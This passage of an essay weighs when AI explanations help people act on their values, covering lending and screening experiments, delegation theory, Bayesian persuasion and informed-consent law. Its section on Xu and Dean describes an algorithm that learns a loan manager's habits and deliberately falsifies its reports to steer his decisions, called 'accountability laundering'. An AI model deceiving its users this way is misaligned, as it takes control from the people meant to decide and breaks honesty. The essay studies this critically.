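With fixed pay, g is zero, so people lose nothing by looking at the explanation. When pay depends on repayment, g is positive and they stand to lose something by looking. When the profiles don't mention race or gender, p is close to zero, so they again lose almost nothing. Chan's results have the same pattern. The formula doesn't explain why about 45% of people with fixed pay also avoided the explanation, though they may just have been in a hurry. Only the extra nine percentage points or so are evidence of wilful ignorance.

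If guilt is part of a participant's full values, w, then avoiding the explanation can be rational, as it was for the loan officer who would have felt guilty about knowingly refusing a victim of discrimination. But a participant who cares about whether borrowers suffer discrimination should want to know, because the AI penalises the borrower whether or not the participant reads about it.

Chan also let participants pay to reduce other people's bonuses. On average, they took away 13.3% of the earnings of people who had a stake in repayment and had accepted biased recommendations. Penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the rating. In the registered plan, taking away a dollar cost only a cent, so the penalties show that people disapproved of wilful ignorance, but not that they would give up much money to punish it.

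Avoidance may not prevent many overrides. If the extra 8.8% of participants who avoided the explanation would have responded to it like everyone else, avoidance kept fewer than one participant in a hundred from overriding the AI. However, the formula implies that people who would have overridden the AI gain the most by not looking. At the extreme, if all of those extra participants would have overridden the AI, avoidance stopped nearly nine in a hundred from doing so.

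A problem with making explanations optional in a lending tool is that the officers who avoid opening them may be the ones whose decisions the explanations would have changed.

### Paying for an explanation

People may also turn down an explanation because they don't realise it would help them. Chan tested this in a second experiment, registered as *Value of AI Explanations* (2025). Participants earned a bonus for correctly predicting whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the borrower high risk. The borrower had also been out of work for two years, which usually means someone has lost a job.

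Chan asked participants how much they would pay for an explanation that named the main feature behind the label. A random draw set the price, and participants bought the explanation only if they had offered at least that much. Since the offer didn't affect the price, their best strategy was to state what the explanation was worth to them.

Each participant then read a private note explaining that the borrower had spent those two years on an accredited training programme. The participant then made another offer.

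The note should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose, as an invented example, that the employment gap causes half of all high-risk labels, and that 60% of borrowers with such a label default. Without the note, participants should predict default whatever the explanation shows, so it doesn't help them. With the note, they know that a label caused by the gap is misleading. Suppose the risk of default is then 20% if the gap caused the label, but still 60% if something else did. Without the explanation, the average risk is 40%, so they should predict repayment and will be right 60% of the time. With the explanation, they can predict repayment when the gap caused the label and default when it didn't, and will be right 70% of the time.

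In the experiment, the amount people offered fell by 25.6% after they read the note. It rose by 23.7% among people given a short tutorial on how the note and the explanation fit together. Chan planned for everyone to make their offers in the same order, so some of the fall could have come from boredom or fading curiosity. But the tutorial group made their offers in that order too, so the order can't explain why theirs rose.

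The participants seem to have treated the note as a substitute for the explanation, even though each was useful only in combination with the other. Loan officers could easily do the same. An officer who knows why an applicant was out of work may think there is nothing more to learn, and not check whether the model penalised the applicant for the employment gap. If a bank asked its officers how much explanations were worth to them, those with the most private information would underestimate the value.

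### Gendered words and women's colleges

Chan's participants decided what happened to borrowers. In two other fairness studies, participants made predictions or classifications, so it is harder to tell what they wanted.

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), participants judged people's occupations from short biographies, such as whether someone was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer, and some participants saw highlights on the words that had influenced the recommendation. When these words were gendered and had nothing to do with the job, participants thought the AI was less fair and overrode more of the recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. When the words seemed relevant to the job, participants were more likely to follow stereotyped recommendations that were wrong. Neither kind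 of highlighting helped participants tell correct from incorrect recommendations.

This looks like a reflex, but the overrides alone are not enough to establish that. Suppose an AI classifies 20 women as teachers, of whom 12 are teachers and eight are professors. A participant who sees "she" highlighted overrides half of these recommendations at random. On average, this corrects four of the AI's mistakes and creates six new ones, so correct answers fall from 12 to 10. Someone who thinks mistaking a female professor for a teacher is more than one and a half times as bad as the reverse would still consider this an improvement.

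But that person could do better by reading the full biographies, which participants had in front of them, more closely and overriding only the recommendations that seem wrong. This would correct the AI's mistakes without adding as many new ones. The highlights changed how often people overrode the AI but not how well they chose when to do it, which suggests that many were reacting to the highlighted words. Some may still have objected on principle to any recommendation based on gender.

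The results were quite different in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). Goyal, Baumler and colleagues asked people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. They had deliberately trained two biased models. One used gender, a protected feature, and the other used the applicant's university, a proxy for gender because some were women's colleges. Each participant saw two rounds of ten profiles with the model's predictions, and some also saw how much each feature had contributed to each prediction.

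The explanations helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used university. In both cases, people who saw explanations agreed more with the biased predictions and made less fair decisions. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang and others in which explanations also made decisions less fair, even after people stopped seeing the model's predictions.

People don't always override a model when they see that gender affected its output. But the participants in Goyal and colleagues' study who noticed the bias and still followed the model may not have been ignoring their values. They had to predict whether the applicant would pay on time, and someone who believes that lenders should treat women equally can still predict that a particular woman will pay late. Chan's participants could act on a belief in equal treatment by approving a loan, but Goyal's had no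 way to say separately what they thought the lender should do.

Halfway through the study, the researchers told participants about the bias, saying that the model's demographic parity was below 80%. They also told some participants which universities were strongly associated with women. Demographic parity compares how often a model gives each group a favourable prediction. In the profiles that participants saw, the model predicted on-time repayment for two in five women and three in five men, a ratio of 67%.

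In the university condition, people who received both facts became more aware of the unfairness and made more favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group. Giving people an explanation and telling them that the model was biased also helped. An explanation alone had not helped because people can't learn from a list of feature weights what a university is a proxy for. They needed that fact to apply their values, just as the loan officer needed to know why an applicant had been in a job for only eight months.

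However, the researchers hadn't mentioned fairness before this point. Some participants may have changed their predictions because they now knew what the study was about.

### Explanations that people defer to

An explanation can also make people less likely to act on their own judgement. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, let researchers study how it screened 48 entries to a health equity challenge. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes how 72 experts and 156 community volunteers decided which entries should advance. The screeners worked either alone, with a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

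Screeners who received AI advice, with or without a rationale, were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry. For criteria that people could check against facts, the rationale made no significant difference. For subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. So the rationale most influenced the questions that should have depended most on screeners' own opinions and values. Experts were as susceptible as volunteers.

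Versions of the study differ on how explanations affected decision quality. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, reports that screeners made better decisions with recommendations than without them, and that adding a rationale brought no further improvement. In a 2026 version, according to Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. The rationales also led screeners to reject many more entries that an independent expert panel thought should have gone through.

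Here a good decision is one that the panel agreed with. Lane and colleagues point out that judging creative work has no verifiable answer, so a screener could disagree with the panel for good reasons. But it is hard to defend the additional disagreements this way. They arose because screeners went along with GPT-4, and there is no sign that the screeners had discovered something they cared about.

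GPT-4 produced the rationales the same way it produced the recommendations, by generating plausible text, and Lane and colleagues warn that the rationales don't describe the model's internal workings. A screener who read one learned an argument for rejecting the entry, which may have had nothing to do with why GPT-4 recommended rejection. Chan's participants, by contrast, learned something true about the model, so the screening study isn't evidence against telling people facts of that kind.

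Persuasive reasoning may also lead people to rely less on their private information. In the experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants first judged candidates on their own and then saw an AI's recommendation with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. Because they had already answered, they couldn't have been using the recommendation merely to avoid thinking. In one condition, they also knew how well each candidate's personality fitted. As the title indicates, people who saw the reasoning trusted the AI more and relied less on what only they knew.

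One remedy is to encourage people to question the advice. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when urged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. Lane and colleagues found that screeners who clicked around more when the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale. This is only a correlation, and people who already doubted the advice may have clicked more to find reasons to reject it.

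True explanations can also lower people's scores. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, tested four kinds of explanation on 8,860 adults. Participants imagined they had applied for credit and decided whether to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision in each of five cases. They earned money for every correct answer. The simplest explanation listed the data available to the algorithm. The second named the features that mattered, the third gave both kinds of information, and the fourth gave both along with the exact rule the algorithm had applied.

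On average, people judged the decisions best with the list of data. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were more confident but less accurate. The list helped people notice that the algorithm had ignored something relevant, but it made them worse at spotting incorrect data. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who know the rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. Everyone in the experiment received some kind of explanation, so it didn't test whether people would have done better with none.

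These results also can't show whether participants' challenges served their values. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it matched their own prediction of who would fall behind on payments. A participant who challenged an accurate rejection because the rule seemed unfair would have lost money for it.

Explanations may be too persuasive in medicine as well. DHInsights (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care doctors and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images. The help they received included an AI's prediction alone and explanations written by a language model. According to DHInsights, adding an explanation might do more harm than good in some situations.

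*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Including an explanation made no significant difference. That result averages explanations that helped with others that hurt, and the experiments it compares differed in many other ways. The meta-analysis covers only measured performance, so it can't show whether explanations helped people act on values that the score omitted.

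### What a risk score does on its own

Most experiments on explanations use decisions made with a prediction alone as the baseline. But the prediction may already have changed how people weigh what they care about. Green and Chen (2021) found this effect in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, where they asked 2,140 members of the public to decide on pretrial release for defendants or on government loans for home improvements.

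When participants saw an algorithm's risk score, they predicted risk more accurately, but they also weighed it differently in their decisions. In the bail cases, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, they became more cautious, which reduced the amount of government aid by 8.3%. Green and Chen argue that both decisions involve aims other than reducing risk, and that seeing a risk score can draw people's attention away from those aims.

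This makes overrides harder to interpret. Suppose a loan officer who has seen no score is willing to lend at a default risk of up to 25%, because they also care about helping people who have trouble getting credit. After seeing scores for a while, the officer lends only up to 20%, where the bank breaks even. An explanation then reminds the officer why some applicants have trouble getting credit, and the officer lends to someone with a 22% risk. The explanation has lowered the bank's expected profit compared with the decision based on the score alone, but the officer would have made the same loan without any AI.

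An experimenter can check for this by including a group that sees neither the prediction nor the explanation, as Lane and colleagues did. Without that group, the experimenter may mistake a preference created by the score for the officer's own.

### Scores without values

Few of these researchers measured what their participants cared about beyond the score. Chan came closest, by checking that beliefs about risk didn't account for the overrides, but he inferred people's concern for fairness from their behavior. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions* (2026), Yang, Kagawa and Baba varied how closely explanations matched 167 participants' own criteria, partly because they worried that an explanation that matched someone's criteria could be used to manipulate them, even if it was inaccurate. An experimenter who knows what people value can therefore test whether an explanation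 helps them act on those values or uses the values to manipulate them.

Without such measurements, we can still learn something from the direction in which decisions move.

| | Measured score rises | Measured score falls |
|---|---|---|
| More overrides | People have probably noticed bad advice | People may be acting on values the score omits, or making mistakes |
| Fewer overrides | People are using the advice better, but may be giving up values of their own | People are following bad advice |

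Chan's overrides belong in the top right because they went against the recommendation that would have maximised profit. Unmodelled values are a plausible defence of an explanation there. The increase in wrongful rejections in the screening study belongs in the bottom right, where this defence is weakest. It could work there only if the screeners had wanted to reject those entries all along and needed the rationale as an excuse.

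The bottom-left case is easy to overlook because an experimenter would report it as a success. Suppose an explanation persuades surgeons to follow a model that maximises five-year survival, and more of their patients survive. If some of those patients would have accepted a lower chance of survival to keep their voices, the explanation has raised u and lowered w. The hospital couldn't learn this from the survival figures, so somebody would have to ask the patients.

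## Whose values should count when they conflict with the measured objective?

A loan officer who lends to a victim of discrimination at an expected loss is spending the bank's money on a value that the bank may not share. The argument for giving the officer the explanation anyway has four premises:

1. The officer holds an unmodelled value.
2. The explanation contains a fact that could change which decision is best by that value.
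3. The officer is entitled to act on the value in this decision.
4. The gain on that value outweighs the loss on the measured objective.

A low score is not evidence that the officer holds such a value, because confused officers also lose money. Hullman and colleagues set a standard for researchers who attribute a low score to bias, and anyone who attributes one to conscience needs evidence too. Many explanations, such as lists of feature weights, also leave out the relevant fact.

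In the loan example, an officer with v = 4 gains 0.75 on w per rejected applicant while the bank loses 1.25 on u. The 0.75 already subtracts the bank's loss, but the officer chose the exchange rate and the bank bears the loss. A bank with no interest in fair lending would get nothing in return. The calculation can therefore justify the explanation only if the officer has the authority to set that rate. The physics student's case is much easier, because most of the regret she risks is her own.

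### A prejudiced officer and a surgeon with a record to protect

Suppose a model recommends approving a loan for an applicant with a 5% risk of default, which gives the bank an expected profit of 7.5. The explanation lists what counted in her favour, including six years of repayments to a lender that serves the local Muslim community. The loan officer, who dislikes Muslims, learns from this that she is Muslim and refuses the loan.

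If avoiding this loan is worth 9 to him, lending scores −1.5 on w and refusing scores 0. The explanation has made him better off by 1.5, but the bank has lost 7.5 and the applicant has lost her loan. He holds a value that the model leaves out, the explanation is relevant to it, and by his own weighting the gain exceeds the loss. So if the argument for explaining fails here, it must be because he isn't entitled to act on that value.

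In the other case, a model recommends an operation that would raise a patient's chance of survival from 50% to 70%. The surgeon learns from the explanation that the patient's weak lungs make the operation unusually risky. The hospital publishes each surgeon's success rate, and hers is 92%. She declines to operate because a patient with a 70% chance of survival would lower her expected success rate.

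The surgeon who declined to operate on throat cancer also lowered a patient's chance of survival, but to preserve the patient's speech and with the patient's agreement. This surgeon, by contrast, lowers her patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points to protect her own reputation. Her motive is easier to remove than the officer's prejudice. The hospital could compare her patients' deaths with the number predicted for them, so that a risky patient would no longer be expected to hurt her record.

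A bank worried about prejudice could explain only its rejections. Explaining an approval might reveal the applicant's religion and lead a prejudiced officer to refuse the loan, but an officer who otherwise follows the model would refuse rejected applicants anyway. This defence is only partial, because an officer could still use the explanations to find rejected applicants from his own group and approve them.

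### Leaving some preferences out

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi holds that the final test of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own preferences, a principle he calls preference autonomy. But he distinguishes the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the best state of mind for choosing. This supports giving explanations, because an explanation that corrects a factual error brings someone's choices closer to their true preferences.

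Harsanyi also gives free choice a value of its own. Suppose one option would produce social utility W\* and another would produce a lower utility, W\*\*. He would permit the second option as long as W\*\* + V is at least W\*, where V is the utility of being free to choose. His example is reading a book for entertainment when you could be looking after the poor. The student can appeal to V when she chooses her major, but the loan officer, who decides on behalf of an employer, has less basis for doing so.

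The prejudiced officer might still dislike Muslims no matter how much he knew or how carefully he reasoned. Harsanyi handles such cases by excluding clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from social utility, even when they are true preferences. He argues that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another out of malice.

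The political philosopher Robert Goodin takes a similar approach in *Laundering preferences* (1995). People who worry about perverse preferences usually want to protect the potential victims with rights. Goodin thinks this gives up on preferences too early, because theorists tend to record how someone ranks outcomes but ignore why. Those reasons may justify excluding some preferences before we add up the rest. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), the legal scholar Howard Chang discusses this proposal along with one by Ronald Dworkin, who would count people's preferences about their own goods and opportunities but not about what other people get.

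Dworkin devised his test for public policy, and the cases here show what happens if we apply it to people at work.

| | Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences | Dworkin's exclusion of preferences about what others get |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who dislikes Muslims | Excluded | Excluded |
| Officer who wants to help victims of discrimination | Counted, if the motive is sympathy | Excluded |
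| Surgeon who protects her success rate | Counted | Counted |

Dworkin's test treats the two officers alike, and neither test excludes the surgeon's concern for her reputation. If we added up the interests of everyone affected, her patient's survival would presumably outweigh that concern. But a hospital would be right to object even without this calculation, because it gives her the authority to decide about operations so that she can act for her patients.

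Leaving a preference out of the calculation also doesn't stop anyone from acting on it. Good's theorem applies only to the utility function that the decision maker maximises. If the bank ignores the officer's dislike when it values the explanation, the result for this applicant is −7.5, even though the officer reasons perfectly. To avoid that loss, the bank still has to keep the information from him or take the decision away from him.

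The obvious objection to filtering values is that whoever does it imposes their own. A bank that decides which of its officers' values count is doing what the commenter on Jessica Hullman's post disliked about black-box algorithms. Chang reports a version of this objection from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that ignoring people's preferences about others undercounts the people who hold them and so fails to treat them with equal respect. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell would count every taste, including a taste for fairness. Harsanyi himself pointed out that Leonard Nelson's earlier theory had no clear formal criterion for which interests are legitimate, and he left the problem for another occasion.

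However, counting every desire can also justify harming people. The utilitarian R. M. Hare argued that, in practice, malicious desires are never intense enough to outweigh the harm they would do. Chang answers that if they aren't intense enough, they may be numerous enough. Suppose that refusing the Muslim applicant lowers her utility by 30 and the bank's by 7.5, and that each prejudiced person who hears of it gains 1.5 from the satisfaction. The refusal would increase total utility if there were 26 such people, but not if there were 24. Most of us would judge the refusal the same way in either case.

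So neither policy is neutral. A filter is easier to defend if it follows from the purpose of the decision-maker's authority and the decision-maker knows about it in advance. Hospitals let surgeons decide for the benefit of patients, so a surgeon may consider a patient's speech but not the surgeon's own reputation. Whether a loan officer may spend the bank's money on victims of discrimination depends on what the bank has told its officers about the purpose of their discretion. If the bank advertises a commitment to fair lending, it can hardly call the officer's loan a misuse of authority.

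### How much discretion to leave

A bank may be willing to accept some loans it dislikes because its officers know things it doesn't. In what economists call a delegation problem, a principal, such as the bank, has to decide how much freedom to give an agent who knows more but has different goals. In 1984, Bengt Holmström studied a principal who can't pay the agent to share its goals, but can choose a set of permitted decisions and let the agent pick from it. Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek later studied which set is best in *Optimal Delegation* (2008), including when it is a simple range.

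For example, suppose the right size for a loan is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000, and only the officer knows it. The officer always wants to lend $2,000 more than the right size. The bank's loss grows with the square of the error.

- If the bank fixes every loan at $5,000, the average squared error is about 8.3 million.
- If the officer has complete freedom, it is 4 million.
- If the officer may lend anything up to $8,000, it is about 2.9 million.

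The best cap in this example is $10,000 minus the size of the disagreement. If the officer wanted to lend $5,000 too much, the cap would be $5,000 and the officer would always lend that amount, so the bank would gain nothing from giving the officer discretion.

The choice between lending and refusing works in a similar way. Suppose all the applicants in a rejected group are victims of discrimination, and their default risks are spread evenly from 10% to 40%, averaging 25% as before. After an interview, the officer knows each applicant's risk. The bank wants to lend only at risks of up to 20%, but an officer with v = 4 will lend at up to 28%. Even so, the officer's decisions earn the bank an average of 0.3 per applicant, compared with 0 if it refuses everyone. The bank should therefore let this officer decide, and should withdraw that discretion only if v were above 5.

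The bank could do better still by limiting the officer to approving one rejected applicant in three. The officer would choose the safest third, whose risks run from 10% to 20%, and the bank would earn about 0.83 per applicant, as much as if the officer shared its aims. The limit works because the bank and the officer rank the applicants the same way and disagree only about how many to approve. If the group also included seasonal workers, the officer would use some of the quota to approve victims of discrimination over less risky seasonal workers.

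A quota also limits the loss an explanation can cause. In the original loan example, letting an officer with v = 4 override only one rejection in ten cuts the bank's loss from 1.25 to 0.25 per rejection, and the officer can still help the applicants who seem most deserving. But a quota would only limit how many applicants an officer could refuse out of prejudice, and each of those refusals would still be unacceptable.

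### Telling the officer only part of the truth

Another approach leaves the officer free to decide but controls what the officer learns. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this strategy in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). An adviser commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and the decision maker knows the rule and interprets every message correctly. In their leading example, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. A prosecutor who chooses the right kind of investigation can get the judge to convict 60% of all defendants.

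A bank can do something similar with explanations. Suppose it has rejected 100 applicants, of whom 50 are victims of discrimination and 50 are seasonal workers, all with the usual 25% risk of default. The officer has v = 7.5, so a loan is worth making, judged by w, if the applicant is more than one-third likely to be a victim of discrimination. The bank wants as few of these loans as possible.

If the bank explains nothing, the chance is a half for everyone, and the officer lends to all 100. If the bank explains everything, the officer lends to the 50 victims. The bank could also choose to identify only 25 of the victims, picked at random, and describe the other 75 applicants as having "insecure work". A third of those 75 are victims, so the officer gains nothing on average by lending to them. If the officer then follows the model, only 25 people get loans.

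| What the bank explains | Loans | Average u per rejected applicant | Average w per rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | −2.5 | 1.25 |
| Everything | 50 | −1.25 | 2.5 |
| The reason for 25 of the victims | 25 | −0.625 | 1.25 |

Every message is true, and the officer knows exactly what the bank is doing. But the officer does no better on w than without an explanation, because the whole benefit goes to the bank.

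Kamenica and Gentzkow's method shows why the bank can't do better than this. Under any rule, the officer's beliefs about the applicants must average to the true proportion, one half. The bank loses nothing on an applicant when the officer's belief is at or below one third, and loses 2.5 otherwise. It therefore wants as many applicants as possible at exactly one third, offset by as few as possible above one half. Each applicant at certainty offsets more applicants at one third than an applicant at any lower belief would, so the bank puts three quarters of the applicants at one third and the rest at certainty.

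The bank would do best to say nothing to an officer with v = 4, because that officer refuses everyone unless an explanation gives a reason to lend. An adviser that cares only about the measured objective will therefore sometimes explain a lot and sometimes explain nothing, depending on which values it needs to work around.

Selective disclosure can also protect people. A bank that removes the Muslim lender's name from the explanation before the prejudiced officer sees it withholds a fact for the applicant's benefit. Withholding the reason is harder to defend when the officer wants to help 25 people whose applications fail only because the bank didn't disclose it. Anyone judging the policy should ask what the officer would have done with the missing fact, and whether the officer would have been entitled to do it.

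### Steering a decision maker with false reports

An adviser willing to give false reports can go further. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) models an algorithm that learns how a person responds to its reports and then adjusts them to steer the person toward a target decision. In one example, a loan manager underestimates high probabilities. If the algorithm reports that an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, he treats it as 67%. The algorithm therefore reports 94%, which he treats as 80%.

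The algorithm can learn a manager's habits from a period in which it reported honestly. In Xu and Dean's main example, it mostly needs data on how he treats two applicants who look the same to him but have different scores. Steering fails only if no report would lead him to make the desired decision. Xu and Dean assume that he has no private information, so their algorithm never steers him away from something he was right about, but a real system could easily do so.

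Correcting the manager's misperception arguably serves him, since he presumably wants to get the probabilities right. But Xu and Dean use the same method for a judge who is more lenient towards women. To get the same decision for a man and a woman, the algorithm exaggerates its report on the man and tones down its report on the woman. They leave open whether the leniency comes from prejudice or from the judge's knowledge that women are more likely to turn up in court. A system like this would also cancel out an officer's deliberate concern for victims of discrimination, because it learns only how reports lead to decisions.

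People may also notice that the algorithm is offsetting their preferences. Suppose an officer wants to treat a group of applicants as if their odds of repaying were twice as high as they are. For an applicant with a 50% chance, the algorithm halves the odds and reports 33%. The officer works this out and multiplies the reported odds by four, so the algorithm reports 20%. This continues until nearly everyone in the group gets a report close to zero and the officer ignores it.

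Xu and Dean show that when both sides anticipate each other from the start, the algorithm can credibly report only a range, such as "between 40% and 70%". The more the two sides disagree, the less informative the best available ranges become. If they disagree enough, the algorithm sends the same message about everyone, and the bank loses the benefit of its model because it wouldn't let officers act on values it disliked.

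Xu and Dean also warn of "accountability laundering", in which people seem to have the final say and take the blame, while the decisions are the ones the algorithm's designer wanted. They leave open whether an algorithm that could explain its advice would have more influence over someone with different aims. The GPT-4 screening study suggests that it might, because written rationales made people more likely to follow the model's advice on subjective questions.

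### What a regulator should ask to have explained

In these examples, an adviser controls what a decision maker knows. A regulator, by contrast, knows far less about a lender's model than the lender does. In the 2023 version of *Unpacking the Black Box*, Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess treat this as a delegation problem in which the regulator can restrict only what appears in a simple description of the model, such as a regression of the credit score on a few variables.

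In the version they solve, the regulator in effect sets the part of the model that the description captures, and the lender chooses the rest. Their example is a manager who scores job applicants. If the company asks only how college degrees affect the score, the manager can still penalise gaps in a CV. If gaps are more common among women, the score can pass the check and still disadvantage women.

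They tested the idea on credit bureau data, with a complex credit score built from more than 500 features. An unregulated lender would be 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. The gap fell to 0.9 points when the regulator used a description that best summarised the model's average behaviour, and almost to zero when it used one aimed at differences between the groups. Forcing the lender to use a simple, fully transparent model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse.

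In theory, full transparency was best only when the model the regulator wanted was easier to describe than the regulator's disagreement with the lender. A regulator that wants to protect a particular value should therefore usually state its concern first, then ask for an explanation that addresses it. The regulator also has to know what to worry about, because an explanation aimed at differences between men and women might show nothing about applicants who lost their jobs for being trans.

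Explaining a rejection to a loan officer helps only if that officer cares, but a regulator who receives an explanation can change the rule for every applicant.

### Alternatives to explaining

Even if the officer is entitled to act on a value, an explanation may not be the best way to serve it. The bank could instead add the value to the model's objective, stop the model from using a feature, or refer the case to someone else.

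Suppose the bank agrees that a loan to a victim of discrimination is worth an extra 4. It can add this to the objective, and the model will recommend such loans up to a default risk of 28%. The bank's expected profit falls by 1.25 per rejected applicant, the same as when an officer with v = 4 sees the explanation, but every victim in the group now gets the same recommendation. If the bank relied on explanations instead, and its officers' values were spread evenly from 0 to 5, only half of the officers would lend, so an applicant's chances would depend on which officer handled the application. To change the objective, though, somebody has to record why people lost their jobs, and the bank has to agree on a number. The same approach wouldn't work for the physics student, because her values may be unlike anyone else's and may not exist until she hears about the department.

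Forbidding a feature is simpler but cruder. If the bank bars its model from using time in the current job, the model can no longer tell the rejected group from three times as many similar applicants whose default risk is only 5%. The average risk is 10%, so it approves everyone. All the victims and all the seasonal workers get loans, and the bank loses 2.5 per person it would otherwise have rejected, twice as much as before. Another feature may also act as a substitute for the missing one, as a university can for gender. A ban makes most sense when a feature shouldn't affect anyone's decision and the model performs nearly as well without it. Hiding religion from the prejudiced officer meets both conditions.

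If a surgeon is worried about her success rate, the natural remedy is to refer the patient and let a colleague with no published record to protect decide. The patient needs someone who will use the explanation properly, and withholding it from the first surgeon might leave her unprepared for the weak lungs if she did operate. But referral takes time, and the colleague may lack private information that the first surgeon has, so a hospital wouldn't want to refer every case. Referral also doesn't help when the whole profession neglects a value.

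| Option | When it works best | Who decides how much to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the output | Values differ between people or are hard to write down, and the decision maker may act on them | The decision maker, case by case |
| Add the value to the objective | Many similar decisions, a recorded fact and an agreed weight | The organisation, in advance |
| Forbid a feature | The feature should never count, and good substitutes for it are rare | Whoever makes the rule |
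| Refer the case | The decision maker has a conflict of interest or a prejudice | The person who takes over |

The bank can combine these options. It might add an agreed weight on discrimination to the model and still explain the remaining rejections, so that officers can spot cases nobody had recorded. The bank would then learn from their overrides which values the model leaves out.

### Who bears the measured loss

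If the student enrols in physics, she is the one who may regret it, but an officer's loan costs the bank's owners money, or other borrowers if the bank raises its interest rates to compensate. The loan can also harm the person the officer meant to help, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one who never got the loan. The measured objective doesn't include that harm, and the officer may overlook it too.

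Another reader who commented on Jessica Hullman's post asked who is responsible when a model gives a loan a 65% chance of default and an officer approves or denies it. The reader compared this to a car accident caused by faulty brakes, where the courts may have to decide whether the driver or the manufacturer is responsible. The bank can settle much of the question beforehand for expected losses. An officer with v = 4 who sees every reason will approve 50 out of 100 rejected applicants, at an expected loss of $250 each. A bank that wants to allow this can set aside $12,500 per 100 rejections and judge the officer by how well they spend it.

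If the bank makes officers bear the loss through their pay, it finds out whether they care enough to give up their own money. But the officers may also stop reading the explanations, as Chan's participants tended to do when their bonuses depended on repayment.

A hospital can't let its surgeons lower patients' chances of survival by up to a set amount, because the patients would bear the loss. A patient can agree to a lower chance of survival to keep their voice, but can only make that choice if both the patient and the surgeon have the explanation.

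## When is an explanation owed whatever it does to the decision?

If a hospital tells throat cancer patients that an operation will take away their speech, some will decline it, and the hospital's survival figures may fall. The hospital must tell them anyway, because the decision is theirs. It would have to tell them even if the information changed no patient's choice and so had no value for the decision.

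So people can have a claim to an explanation whether or not it raises anyone's score on u or w. Medicine has the longest experience with such claims.

A commenter on Jessica Hullman's post invoked the Belmont Report's principle of respect for persons, which requires researchers to treat people as capable of making their own decisions and to protect those who are less capable. Withholding information that people need for a considered judgement, without a compelling reason, disrespects them. Because the duty to do good is a separate principle, a researcher who is certain that a trial would benefit a volunteer still has to explain it and ask for consent, and the volunteer may refuse, even for a bad reason.

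Outside research, the courts have had to decide what doctors must tell their patients.

### What doctors must tell patients

Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Women with diabetes tend to have large babies, whose shoulders can get stuck during delivery. Her risk of this was about 9 to 10%, but her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, didn't mention it. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

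McLellan testified that she withheld this risk from her patients because most would then ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. In effect, she predicted that the explanation would have a negative behavioural value. The UK Supreme Court rejected this reason for silence in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

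Neither half of the test depends on whether the patient will choose well, or even differently. Suppose an operation raises a patient's chance of survival from 70% to 80% and has a 1% chance of making her permanently hoarse. If she would accept a much larger risk of hoarseness, she will have the operation whether or not she hears about this one, so the information has no value to her decision. But she may still attach significance to the risk because she wants to know what she is agreeing to, and if she does, her doctor has to tell her about it.

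The Court also declined to set a percentage above which a risk becomes material. The significance of a risk depends on its nature, how it would affect the patient's life, what she hopes to gain from treatment and what alternatives she has. A 1% risk of hoarseness matters more to a singer than to most people. The patient must also be able to understand what the doctor tells her. Bombarding her with technical information or routinely asking for a signature doesn't fulfil the duty, so handing her a printout of 40 feature weights presumably wouldn't either.

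The decision does matter when a patient sues for compensation. She normally has to show that she would have chosen differently if she had known, and that this would have avoided the injury. The lower courts had found that Montgomery would not have chosen a caesarean. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because McLellan herself had said that Montgomery would no doubt have requested one. If a patient would have chosen the same treatment anyway, a doctor who failed to inform her has still breached the duty, but probably won't have to pay compensation.

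### Which alternatives, and whose record

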